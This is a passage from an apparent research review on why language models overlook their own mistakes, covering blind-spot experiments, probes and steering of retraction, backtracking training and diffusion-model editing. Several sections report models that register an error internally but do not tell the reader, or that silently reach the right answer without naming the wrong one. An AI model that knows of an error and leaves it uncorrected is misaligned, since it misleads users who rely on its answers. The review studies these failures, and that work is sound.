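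To test whether the extra copy helps simply by pointing to the error, the researchers placed it among the model's own thoughts instead. Qwen 2.5 72B then named the error 23% of the time, compared with 17% in the baseline and 70% when the copy was presented as a memory in the system role. The copy's source clearly matters, but the role explains only part of the effect. When the researchers kept the system role and replaced the word "memory" with a nonsense tag, the rate fell to 30%, about the same as for a copy in plain brackets. Much of the effect in that model seems to come from the meaning of the word "memory".

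Chen and colleagues also scored the final answers of Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic. In the baseline version, Qwen gave the right final answer 77% of the time but named the error in only 17% of cases. Llama gave the right answer 70% of the time and never named the error. Both models usually reached the right answer without mentioning the error, even though the instruction had asked them to identify any mistake. When the claim was presented as a memory, both models named the error far more often. Qwen's accuracy rose to 80% and Llama's fell to 57%, but neither change was statistically significant.

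A model that doesn't announce an error may still have worked out the right value, so the low rate of open correction seen in the blind spot can be a failure of honesty towards the reader rather than of arithmetic. Relabelling also risks making a model accept false claims. When the researchers instructed Qwen to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, the share of false claims it accepted rose from 3% to 70%.

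### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a formal theory of why a model overlooks its own errors. It starts from the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far inside the network. They assume that the state at each step is the previous state plus an update:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + f(h_{t-1}, x_{<t})$$

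Here $h_t$ is the state at step *t*, and $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. An error counts as a small deviation in the state. For each step, a matrix $J_t$ describes how a small change in one state alters the next. Multiplying the matrices for all *T* steps gives the effect on the final state:

$$F_T = J_1 J_2 \cdots J_T$$

In the theory, the spectral radius ρ of the matrix $F_T$ determines whether deviations grow or shrink. ρ is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and it gives the long-run growth factor per step when the matrix is applied repeatedly. If the state were a single number, a deviation multiplied by 1.01 at each step would grow to 2.7 times its original size after 100 steps, while one multiplied by 0.99 would shrink to 0.37 times its original size.

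The main results depend on four assumptions. One specifies the form of the update, and another concerns training. The other two are that no single step can magnify a deviation beyond a fixed limit and that the largest eigenvalue occurs only once. From these, Petrova and Vejsiu claim to prove that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They argue that a growing deviation shifts the model's later predictions until continuing the error seems at least as probable as the correct text. A user's error, by contrast, is fixed text that the model can assess from outside.

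They then define the sensitivity κ of a word such as "Wait" as the size of the change it causes in the state, divided by the sum of that change and the size of the state itself. The word is supposed to trigger a correction exactly when

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The theory has serious faults. Its first equation uses a sum to link the state at one token to the state at the next, but in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, such sums run from one layer to the next while the network processes a single token. The theory's contrast between the two kinds of error also doesn't match the experiment it is meant to explain. In both versions of Tsui's test, the error is fixed text that the model reads rather than generates, and the versions place it under different roles and in different turns.

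If ρ is 1 or more, the right-hand side of the condition for "Wait" is zero or negative, so any word that changes the state at all would satisfy the condition, and the theory gives no way to distinguish "Wait" from a comma. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is vacuous in this range, but their own theorem predicts a blind spot only for models in this range. To account for Tsui's result, they set ρ to 0.95, a value at which the theorem predicts no blind spot. Their proof also arrives at the opposite inequality, with κ below the threshold, before the text reverses it.

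The reported experiments do not fix this problem. One table gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for four language models, but the separate figures for those models in another table (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average about 36%. The theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, so the close match between theory and measurement comes from fitting a line to the data. It may still be true that early errors grow, but this work gives no good reason to believe it.

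### Inserted errors and a model's own

An inserted error can be easier to notice than a natural one, because the model might never have written it and it may clash with the surrounding text. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made recovery artificially easy in their experiment. A model's own error is text that it assigned enough probability to generate, and whatever caused the mistake may also make the model accept it.

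The kind of error inserted makes a large difference. In Jia and Mu's experiment, Gemma 2 9B reached the right answer on 96% of the altered word problems. In the experiment by Silver and colleagues, the larger Gemma 2 27B did so on only 12% of altered problems from the same collection. Jia and Mu used only problems the model had already solved, and changed a single number or operator. Silver and colleagues also allowed changes of meaning, such as turning "60% of $5" into "60% more than $5". These differences may not explain the whole gap, but they mean neither percentage is a general recovery rate.

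Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the models as the user's. The models reached the right answer in only 4% to 11% of cases, so presenting the errors as the user's helped much less than it did for inserted errors. In the remaining cases, it is unclear whether the model lacked the knowledge or again failed to use it, so Tsui does not treat the 64.5% as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

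GPT-4 rejected 87% of false claims in the snowballing study, which seems to conflict with this finding. But Zhang and colleagues chose questions whose wrong answers rest on claims that are easy to check, and they asked about each claim separately. Checking whether 9,677 is divisible by 13 is much easier than finding where a long solution went wrong.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* directly measures how often models recover from natural errors. Four open models made 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems. The analysis kept only problems that a model solved in some attempts but not others, so that the model was known to be capable of solving them. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each faulty attempt. Of 2,017 such attempts, 231 (about 11%) still ended in the right answer, and the rate ranged from 7% to 17% across models. Some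 of these may have been lucky, for instance because a second mistake cancelled the first, and the count does not show whether the model acknowledged the error.

The models also had to state after each step how confident they were that everything so far was correct. At the first wrong step, their average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more in only 60 of the 1,683 attempts that had an earlier step for comparison.

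Models recovered from a wrong step 4 to 23 percentage points more often when the experiment replaced the stated confidence at that step with 10% than when it replaced it with 95%. Adding "Wait" has a similar effect, but this experiment used natural errors and also measured the harm doubt can do. After a correct step, the 10% figure led models to abandon sound reasoning and reduced the share of problems solved by up to 23 points. If doubt helped after wrong steps as much as it hurt after correct ones, adding it would improve results only when more than half of the doubted steps were wrong. Adding "Wait" everywhere would therefore be a poor policy for a model that is usually right.

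Inserted errors remain useful for comparing models and for testing causes, since the experimenter can change one thing at a time. They also resemble some real situations, since a model may have to continue from a faulty search result, another program's output or reasoning that someone has edited, as Jia and Mu point out. To learn how a model treats its own mistakes, researchers need to start from answers the model produced, as Yang and Jia did when they measured retraction rates.

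### Newer models

The commercial models in these insertion experiments are well behind Claude Opus 5.5 and other current systems. One reason is that a researcher must be able to write the beginning of the model's turn to insert an error, and Tsui and Silver and colleagues both report that many companies do not allow this.

Results for reasoning models suggest that the newest systems correct themselves more often when they think first. Tsui found that these models had a small blind spot or a negative one, where negative means that they recovered more often from an error in their own turn than from the same error in the user's turn. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 named the false claim in all 57 trials, with or without a change of role. The advantage can disappear when thinking is off. Averaged over Tsui's three sets, the same network, Qwen3 14B, recovered from 84% of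 errors in its own turn with thinking on and 12% with it off. Fast modes that answer without thinking first may therefore still have the problem.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compares the explanations six frontier models gave after making mistakes with the same models' accuracy and confidence in independent sessions. The explanations did not always match those results, so a model's account of why it went wrong is weak evidence about how it behaves in general.

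## What happens inside the network when a model retracts

When a model doesn't correct its mistake, it may be treating the mistake as true at that moment, or it may have detected the error and continued anyway. The text looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the numbers inside the network to tell which happened. Outsiders can do that only with open models, whose files anyone can download.

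### Wrong answers the model could have rejected

Yang and Jia used two kinds of question that models often get wrong. One kind asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a writer born in Oran, Algeria. The other asks for a famous child of a given parent, such as Joe Jackson. This second kind is hard for models, which can name Tom Cruise's mother more easily than they can name her son when given her name.

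As in the Hillary Clinton example, each model continued from wrong answers that it had the knowledge to reject. The researchers also included correct answers, some of which they supplied themselves, to measure how often a model retracts one.

A larger model judged whether the continuation retracted the answer, which it could do without using the word "wrong". In one example from the judge's instructions, the question is about a football manager born in Sydney, and the reply "Guus Hiddink, born in Melbourne" counts as a retraction because the birthplace it gives conflicts with the question. Hiddink was born in the Netherlands, so a model can correctly reject its answer for a mistaken reason. In a check of 80 cases, the judge agreed with people on 77.

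Two measures summarize the results. Retraction recall is the share of wrong answers that the model retracts, and retraction precision is the share of retracted answers that are wrong.

| Model | Questions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Birthplace | 25.8% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Parent | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Birthplace | 11.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Parent | 2.9% | 96.7% |
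| Olmo 2 7B | Birthplace | 13.2% | 98.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | Parent | 1.5% | 88.2% |

The models seldom retracted an answer, but when they did, the answer was usually wrong. The precision figures for Qwen and Olmo on the parent questions overstate how well the models picked out wrong answers, because each model's set contained 1,000 wrong answers and far fewer right ones (142 for Qwen and 209 for Olmo). Olmo retracted 17 answers, of which 15 were wrong, but about 14 would have been wrong if it had picked 17 at random.

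Recall also depends on how the user asks. Llama's recall rose from 26% to 46% when the birthplace question began with "Can you name" and fell to 6% when it ended with "Just name one", so asking for a short answer may make a model less likely to correct itself. Recall was also higher in the larger Llama 3.1 70B, which retracted 53% of its wrong answers with about the same precision as the 8B model.

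### Reading the model's momentary belief

Yang and Jia used probes to find out why the models kept so many answers they had grounds to reject. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in a state by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the total is high for one kind of example and low for the other.

Yang and Jia trained a probe for each layer on 2,400 trivia answers, half right and half wrong. None of this material involved retraction. They then applied the probes to the hidden state just after each answer in their own test, and called the reading the model's belief. The term describes whether the state resembles those that follow right answers or wrong ones. It doesn't imply that the model has beliefs as people do.

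The probes did poorly at separating right answers from wrong ones in the new test, but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. The model tended to retract an answer when the probe's reading resembled that of a wrong answer and keep it when the reading resembled that of a right one, whether or not the answer was correct. So a model can correctly say that Hillary Clinton was born in Chicago when asked, but after it names her as a New York-born politician, its internal state can still resemble the one that follows a true answer.

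Uncertainty does not explain which answers the model retracts. Yang and Jia tried three measures of it, including how evenly the model spread its probabilities over possible tokens and how often it gave the same answer in five attempts. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen retracted answer above a randomly chosen unretracted one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the three measures scored between 0.505 and 0.533. A model may be unsure of an answer without treating it as wrong.

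### Changing the belief

A probe shows only that a reading and a behaviour go together. To test whether one causes the other, Yang and Jia used activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its hidden states while it runs. They took the average state after right trivia answers and subtracted the average state after wrong ones. At the last token of a new answer, they then added or subtracted a multiple of the difference:

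$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{right}} - \bar{h}_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad h' = h \pm \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original state, $h'$ is the altered state, and α sets the strength of the change. The change was applied in a range of layers, but not to any later token.

Pushing the state towards "wrong" made all three models retract more than 70% of the answers in each set. Pushing it towards "right" cut retraction to almost nothing. Llama's recall on the birthplace questions rose from 26% to 93% with the push towards "wrong" and fell to 0.7% with the push towards "right".

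Steering did not make the models better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. On the birthplace questions, where right and wrong answers were equally common, precision fell to about 50%. Llama retracted 87% of its right answers and 93% of its wrong ones. The experiment identifies something that controls retraction, but steering a model on every answer would make it retract nearly all of them.

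A comparison suggests that the added direction does more than make the model write words of denial. Yang and Jia built another direction from cases in which Llama had retracted an answer. It worked less well on the parent questions than the direction built from unrelated trivia, and it gave less natural text. Over half of the retractions it produced on the birthplace questions had an awkward form, such as the person's name followed by "'s friend" or "'s teammate".

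They also tried the method on 188 school-level mathematics solutions that Llama had got wrong. Steering towards "wrong" around the first mistaken token led to the right answer in 38% of cases. Steering towards "right" did so in 18%, so some of the benefit came from disturbing the model at that point, regardless of direction.

### Stopping and attention

Steering towards "wrong" increases retraction partly by making the model continue after it names a person. Without steering, Llama ended its sentence or its answer immediately after the name in 74% of the birthplace cases, which left it no chance to retract. Steering cut this to 0.2%. The model instead went on to mention details such as the person's birthplace, which exposed the conflict with the question.

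Yang and Jia could produce some of this without steering. When they added the word "is" after the name, Llama had to continue, which gave it a chance to correct itself. Its recall on the birthplace questions rose from 26% to 57%, at a precision of 83%. Adding "Wait" after an inserted error has a similar effect on the blind spot, but "is" doesn't hint that anything is wrong. Adding "is" didn't help on the parent questions, where recall stayed at about 14%. A model may also continue without retracting. Qwen almost always continued past the name on the birthplace questions, but retracted only 11% of its wrong answers.

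The rest of the effect works through attention, which lets the network draw information from earlier tokens as it processes the current one. Attention weights determine how much the network takes from each token, and value vectors carry that information. Steering changed both. To see which mattered, Yang and Jia copied one component at a time from a steered run into an ordinary one, a technique called patching.

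With "is" added, copying the attention weights barely changed Llama's recall on the birthplace questions, from 57% to 59%. Copying the value vectors raised it to 98%, as much as full steering did. On the parent questions, the value vectors accounted for only part of the effect. The information that later tokens received about the answer therefore mattered most, and more attention to the name made little difference.

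### Training the model to judge its answers

Yang and Jia then fine-tuned the models, training them further on a small set of examples. Each example contained a question and an answer, followed by "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer" as appropriate. The table shows Llama's results on new birthplace questions, alongside those for the other changes. The last column is calculated from the reported recall and precision, since the set contained about 600 answers of each kind.

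| Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 26% | 3% |
| "is" added | 57% | 12% |
| Steered towards "wrong" | 93% | 87% |
| Fine-tuned | 85% | 24% |
| Fine-tuned, then steered towards "right" | 28% | 3% |

Unlike steering, fine-tuning made the model much more likely to retract wrong answers than right ones. But it also raised the share of right answers the model retracted from 3% to about 25%. The result was better on the parent questions, where recall and precision were both about 90%.

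After fine-tuning, the original probes' readings matched the facts more closely, and the old steering direction still controlled whether the model retracted. The training seems to have made the model's beliefs more accurate and left their link to retraction in place. But Yang and Jia trained and tested the model on the same kinds of question and taught it to attach a verdict to every answer, so they did not show that it would interrupt a long explanation to correct a date.

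### The reasoning models they left out

Yang and Jia studied mistakes in fast answers, so they excluded reasoning models, which often write "Wait, no" but also go through unnecessary alternatives. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each. At the points in a reasoning trace where the model proposed an answer, they had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They used the difference between the average hidden states at high and low confidence as a steering direction.

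Subtracting that direction at a proposed answer raised the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or a similar word by 36 to 42 percentage points. Adding it lowered the probability by 22 to 34 points. When the researchers kept steering from a proposed answer onwards, the rest of the output became about 1,300 tokens shorter or 2,500 tokens longer on average, depending on whether they added or subtracted the direction.

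The models mostly backtracked to recheck an answer, not to retract it. About 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, though the models proposed an answer about eight times per trace. The confidence direction mostly governs whether a model continues checking an answer it will keep. Cheng and colleagues also point out that adding a direction can control backtracking even if the model normally relies on that direction less than the effect suggests.

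Reasoning training may teach a model to backtrack by using a signal it already had. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed a direction from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, a model without such training, shortly before the point where a reasoning trace backtracked. Adding this direction to a reasoning model built on Llama made it write "Wait" more often, but adding it to Llama itself did not. They studied only one pair of models. The direction was also often present when no backtracking followed, so it can be only part of the mechanism.

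### Models pushed off topic

When a model makes an error naturally, it is hard to tell what went wrong inside the network. For *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) caused the error themselves. They gave five models everyday requests, such as how to add two fractions or organize a closet, and steered each answer towards an unrelated topic. They called recovery from this steering endogenous steering resistance.

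The topics came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of them matching a recognizable concept. McKenzie and colleagues picked a feature unrelated to the request, such as culinary terms for the closet question, and boosted it at every token. They set the strength so that the first attempt would score about 30 out of 100. A Claude model scored the attempts and counted a new one only when the text explicitly started again.

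In one case, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain probability while the researchers boosted a feature for body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and began a proper explanation. The score rose from 0 to 75. The new attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends, because the researchers were still boosting the feature.

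Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 trials and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, restarted and improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. This control shows that steering caused the restarts, but it is weak evidence about ordinary mistakes, since the unsteered answers averaged 91 out of 100 and left little to correct.

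Llama restarted much more often when the prompt told it to "stop and force yourself to get back on track" if it noticed itself drifting. With this instruction, it restarted in 31.7% of trials and improved its answer in 14.8%. About half of the restarts led to a better answer with or without the instruction, so the instruction did not make the model better at recovering once it restarted.

### What sets off the restart

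When a model stops itself mid-answer while researchers alter its internal states (steering), it may be responding to the off-topic text it has already written rather than detecting the steering. McKenzie and colleagues tested this explanation by placing the opening 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers in the model's turn and letting it continue without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, the same requests led to restarts in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those succeeded.

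The visible text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes one less likely. But the tendency to restart is weak even without steering. When a 70-billion-parameter model continued an answer about closets that had wandered into cookery, at least 86% of its continuations did not acknowledge the digression. Some of these may have returned to the topic without comment, which the scoring did not count. McKenzie and colleagues tried a looser scoring method that would have counted them, but dropped it because it gave much higher scores than a human rater did.

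Reading the text only partly explains how the model stays on topic after restarting with the steering still on. In 447 such cases, the text after the restart scored 54.5 on a separate scale of relevance. When the researchers supplied an equally long on-topic passage and let the steered model continue from it, the continuation scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 with no passage. An on-topic passage therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from something inside the network, or from the model's own corrective wording being a better guide than the supplied passage.

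### Switching off 26 features

McKenzie and colleagues looked for internal causes using ablation, which means disabling part of a network and observing what changes. They first found 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with their own questions and answers shuffled among the questions. Setting all 26 to zero reduced Llama's restarts from 7.4% of trials to 5.5%, and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Disabling 26 random features that were about equally active did not reduce successful restarts (4.2%).

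The 26 features evidently contribute to restarting, but only about half of them behaved as an error detector should, by being more active on off-topic text. The others showed little difference or the opposite pattern. In a smaller test, disabling either group alone reduced restarts. With all 26 disabled, the model still restarted about three quarters as often as before, so much of what produces a restart lies outside these features.

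Finally, McKenzie and colleagues tried to teach the behaviour to Llama 3.1 8B. Another model wrote training examples, each containing an off-topic passage, an admission of the mistake and a fresh attempt. In one, an explanation of fractions turns to Roman aqueducts and then returns to common denominators. The training rewarded only the part from the admission onwards, so that the model would not learn to go off topic. With more of these examples in training, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise.

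Yang and Jia's fine-tuning worked better, and the difference in the examples may explain why. Their model saw similar numbers of right and wrong answers and had to learn which to reject. In the steering study, every example with a restart had an obvious reason for one, and the normal answers contained nothing that could be mistaken for a reason to restart. The small model also had to write its second attempt under the same pressure that had spoiled the first, which may have limited how good that attempt could be.

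### Whether an unretracted error is a concealed one

A model's failure to retract a wrong answer is not by itself evidence that it is hiding the error. To conceal an error, a model has to register it in a form that can affect what it writes, and then write as though nothing were wrong. In Yang and Jia's study, the probe reading for a typical unretracted wrong answer resembles the reading for a right one, and the model reveals that it knows otherwise only when asked a separate question. The typical case is therefore not concealment, although the answer still misinforms the reader.

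This inference depends on the probe reading the right activations, and other probes do find traces of unadmitted errors. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize solutions to mathematics problems that end in a wrong answer. On new problems, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.96 across five models. In the model with the highest score, the probe reached 0.79 from the first step alone, while a classifier that saw only the words of that step reached 0.59. The same model rated its confidence in wrong solutions at 4.55 out of 5, nearly as high as for right ones (4.87).

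Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models conceal what they know, but their other experiments suggest a weaker claim. Steering against the error signal raised accuracy by at most four points, and using the probe to choose among twelve attempts worked about as well as choosing at random. They compare the signal to a thermometer, which can show a fever but not cure it. A probe can detect signs of a hard problem or an unreliable method that the model never uses to judge its answer. Calling this concealment assumes that the model can access everything a researcher can extract from it.

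Two further studies support this caution. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a probe that detects corrupted text in a model's context almost perfectly but does not predict whether the final answer will be wrong. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that most of the "hidden knowledge" probes find is already present in the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. Often the only problem is that the threshold between "true" and "false" is in the wrong place, which researchers can correct without looking inside the model.

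The best evidence that models register errors without mentioning them comes from cases where the error visibly affects their behavior. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes into the reasoning traces of models built with DeepSeek's R1. On school-level problems, 55% to 78% of the traces ended in a wrong result but were followed by a right answer. Fewer than 6% openly corrected the mistake. The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models were not simply solving the problem again. It almost disappeared with naturally occurring errors, where at most 1.9% of cases combined a wrong trace with a right answer. Chen and colleagues also found models working out the right result without mentioning the wrong one.

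A model can also detect a user's error without correcting it. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) examined routine requests that contained a false claim. The model's internal representation of the claim was almost the same whether or not it corrected the user, which suggests that the difference arose later, when the response was being selected. If the same happens with a model's own errors, some failures to retract would be closer to concealment than Yang and Jia's results imply.

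Yang and Jia's study and the one by McKenzie and colleagues cover eight small and medium-sized open models from 2024, none with reasoning training. One deals with short factual answers and the other with a disturbance that no user would cause, so neither measures how often models correct themselves in ordinary use. Their causal findings are better supported, since steering had the same effect in all three of Yang and Jia's models, and Cheng and colleagues found something similar in newer reasoning models. Outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on Claude or ChatGPT because they have no access to the hidden states. If such a model drafts first and someone can read the full draft, the text may be enough to show whether the model detected an error. For example, if the draft rejects a dose of 15 mg and the answer still recommends it, the model detected the error but did not report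 it.

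## Training models to go back and correct

Tsui traced the self-correction blind spot to training examples that rarely show a mistake followed by its correction. Ye, Xu and colleagues suggest in *Physics of Language Models* (2025) that such examples are rare because people who notice a mistake while writing an article delete it. Developers can add mistakes and corrections to the training text, so that the model learns to amend what it has written, or they can give the model a way to delete text, which may keep the reader from seeing the mistake at all.

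### Practising on marked mistakes

Ye and colleagues tried the first approach in pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They needed errors and corrections they could be certain of, so they used a program that generates school-level word problems. A typical problem describes how many bags of each kind are in the rooms of several schools. The solution works out one quantity per sentence, as in "Define Dance Studio's School Daypack as p; so p = 17." The arithmetic is easy because only remainders after division by 23 count. Ordering the steps is hard because the model can compute a quantity only after the ones it depends on. The model's usual mistake is to start a sentence about a quantity it can't work out yet.

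The program inserted false starts of this kind into the training solutions. Before each step, with a fixed probability, it named a quantity that couldn't be computed yet, added a special "back" token and then gave the right step. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more errors in their data trained on fewer problems. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. The table gives accuracy on much harder problems that needed 23 operations, for models given the description first and models given the question first.

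| Chance of a false start before each step | Description first | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 78.3% |
| 5% | 83.9% | 78.8% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| 40% | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 94.5% |

Such training mostly didn't teach the model to make errors. After training with a 20% error rate, the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on long problems. At 50%, it went back two to four times. Ye and colleagues explain that the errors are spread over many possibilities. Suppose a step has two right continuations and eight wrong ones. At an error rate of 50%, each right continuation has a probability of 25% and each wrong one only about 6%, so a model that picks the most probable continuation still chooses a right one. The training also didn't make the models compute more unnecessary quantities.

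Detecting mistakes and retrying improved accuracy less than training on errors did, perhaps because the model repeated some mistakes. Ye and colleagues found that, in models trained only on error-free solutions, they could use a probe on the hidden state to predict whether a quantity was ready to be computed. The probe was 99% accurate overall but caught only about 60% of the mistakes the models made. When they used it to send the model back to the end of the previous sentence for another try, accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 78% to just 80%. A perfect detector and up to 50 retries raised it to 87%, still below the 94% achieved by training on errors.

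The timing of the training matters too. A longer version of the paper, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), tests whether a model pretrained on error-free solutions can learn to correct itself afterwards. It first tries LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original network and training a small number of added parameters. LoRA worked much less well than pretraining on errors, and with the fewest added parameters the model did worse than one trained only on error-free solutions. Fine-tuning the whole network worked, but took as much compute as the pretraining. Yang and Jia's fine-tuning succeeded on a smaller scale, but their models only had to judge an answer, not find a better one.

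A reader of such a solution would see the correction as half a sentence, the "back" token and a new start, with no explanation of what was wrong. The abandoned text makes no false claim, since it breaks off before giving a value. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to abandon a bad step early, which is easier than withdrawing a "Yes" that the reader has already taken as the answer.

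Real text doesn't come with its errors labeled, so Ye and colleagues also tried a way to create errors without understanding the problem. They took a random later step from the same solution, inserted it too early as the "error", and followed it with the step that belonged there. In their synthetic setting, this worked nearly as well as properly designed mistakes.

### Backspace and reset

An older approach is to let the model delete its errors. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) gave Llama 2 7B a backspace action that removes the last token, after which the model continues from the shortened text. To teach the model to use it, Cundy and Ermon inserted random tokens into the training text and followed each with a backspace. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model what to do once its own text has drifted away from anything a person would write, so they also trained on the model's own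 output and penalized the drift.

The second change seems to have mattered more. Cundy and Ermon scored how closely generated text resembled human text, with 1 as the maximum. Ordinary training scored 0.85, and adding a backspace to it brought no benefit, with a score of 0.84. The full method scored 0.91.

They also tested arithmetic in unusual number bases. In one example, they asked for 4354 + 33 in base 8, which is 4407, and planted a 5 as the first digit of the answer. The model deleted the 5 but then made its own error, writing 4417. Accuracy improved more when the training errors were plausible digits than when they were random tokens, which suggests that a model learns most from mistakes like those it might make.

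In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to discard a response that was turning harmful by writing a single reset token. The software then returns only the text after the token. The model can still read the discarded text while it writes the new response, which may help it avoid the same fault. In Llama 3 8B, the method cut the share of unsafe responses from 5.3% to 1.5%.

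Two later designs avoid discarding the whole response. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) uses special tokens to mark the start and end of the faulty part, so the model replaces only that part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) argues that the model still has to repeat the faulty passage to identify it, and instead uses a token that specifies how far back to go.

If the software shows each token immediately, the reader sees deleted text appear and then vanish. If it holds the text back until the risk of a reset has passed, the reader sees only a delay. Zhang and colleagues measured about one extra second before the first useful token, on prompts that often caused resets, and a 12% drop in the rate of useful output.

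Deletion without a note is probably what everyone wants for harmful text, but it is less satisfactory for a factual error. A reader who arrives after the deletion sees a clean text, as with hidden drafting, and is not misled. But someone who read "Yes, 2,021 is prime", looked away and repeated it to a colleague gets no notice that the answer has changed. For that reader, deletion without a note is worse than a silent pivot, which leaves both statements on the page, where rereading can reveal the contradiction.

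### Models that rewrite as they go

Diffusion language models need a way to revise because they fill in several positions at once. *BackPlay* (2026) explains that tokens written in the same pass cannot depend on one another, so each may be plausible while the combination is wrong. A model completing "born in ___, ___" might choose "Chicago" for the first blank and "New York" for the second, and the standard design then keeps both. In *Don't Settle Too Early*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to also give each token a confidence score, which determines which tokens it masks again.

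Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, let a model overwrite tokens directly. In each pass, the model finds the most probable token $v_i$ for every position $i$ and its probability $p_i$. Two thresholds then decide what changes:

- If position $i$ is still masked, the model writes $v_i$ there when $p_i > \tau_{\text{mask}}$.
- If position $i$ already holds a different token, the model replaces it with $v_i$ when $p_i > \tau_{\text{edit}}$.

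A low $\tau_{\text{mask}}$ gives a quick, rough draft that relies on later editing. In the 100-billion-parameter version, this fast setting produced 5.9 tokens per pass and averaged 72.3 over 33 benchmarks. A more cautious setting produced 3.6 tokens per pass and averaged 73.5, while the previous model, which could not edit, produced 3.1 and averaged 72.4. Editing therefore mainly increased speed. Bie and colleagues warn that the fast setting can give poor results in general conversation, including stuttering repetitions.

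The model writes in blocks and normally edits only the current one. When Bie and colleagues also let it return to earlier blocks, its average score on ten benchmarks rose from 70.7 to 72.7, with a modest loss of speed. If a product shows each block as soon as it is finished, these later edits could change a sentence that someone has already read.

Such an editor can also make answers worse. Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, examined the smaller version of LLaDA2.1. When asked how far a bus travels in 24 hours if it covers 480 km in 8, the model correctly calculated 1,440 km but then gave the answer as 4,440. When asked which area of eastern Canada, besides Newfoundland, shares its name with a dog breed, it began to discuss ice hockey teams and produced 7,819 tokens of rewrites and denials without reaching the answer, Labrador.

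Yao attributes such failures to the editor's training, which taught it to repair random tokens, such as "banana" in a sentence about a capital city. In use, it has to correct the model's own errors, which look much more plausible. Yao therefore had the model fill in masked text, then trained it to correct the tokens it got wrong and keep those it got right. Accuracy on Chinese school mathematics rose from 82.3% to 87.8%, while the average number of edits per answer fell from 11.9 to 7.5. On the AIME competition, the model still solved 9 of 30 problems, but with a third fewer edits. Yao did not give a comparison model the same extra training on random errors, so some of the gain may come from the additional training itself.

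Masking a doubtful token again and reconstructing it later may work better than replacing it immediately. Yao's earlier paper, *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026), compared the two approaches using the same method to detect suspicious tokens, and remasking gave better results.

Companies have begun releasing diffusion language models, although these remain a minority. Google DeepMind said its experimental model *Gemini Diffusion* can correct errors during generation. According to The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*, Google has since released an open diffusion model, and in early 2026 the startup Inception released Mercury 2, which it calls the first diffusion-based reasoning model.

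Latent reasoning models work through a problem in a series of internal states instead of text, so they can switch answers without the reader seeing it. Researchers can read off the answer each state favours. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks these answers on multiple-choice questions. It counts a reversal when one answer leads for at least three steps, then a different one leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. Reversals happened on 32% of questions, and accuracy was higher on those, but only 52% of reversals ended at the right answer. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option that most resembled the question's wording.

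### When going back is worth the computation

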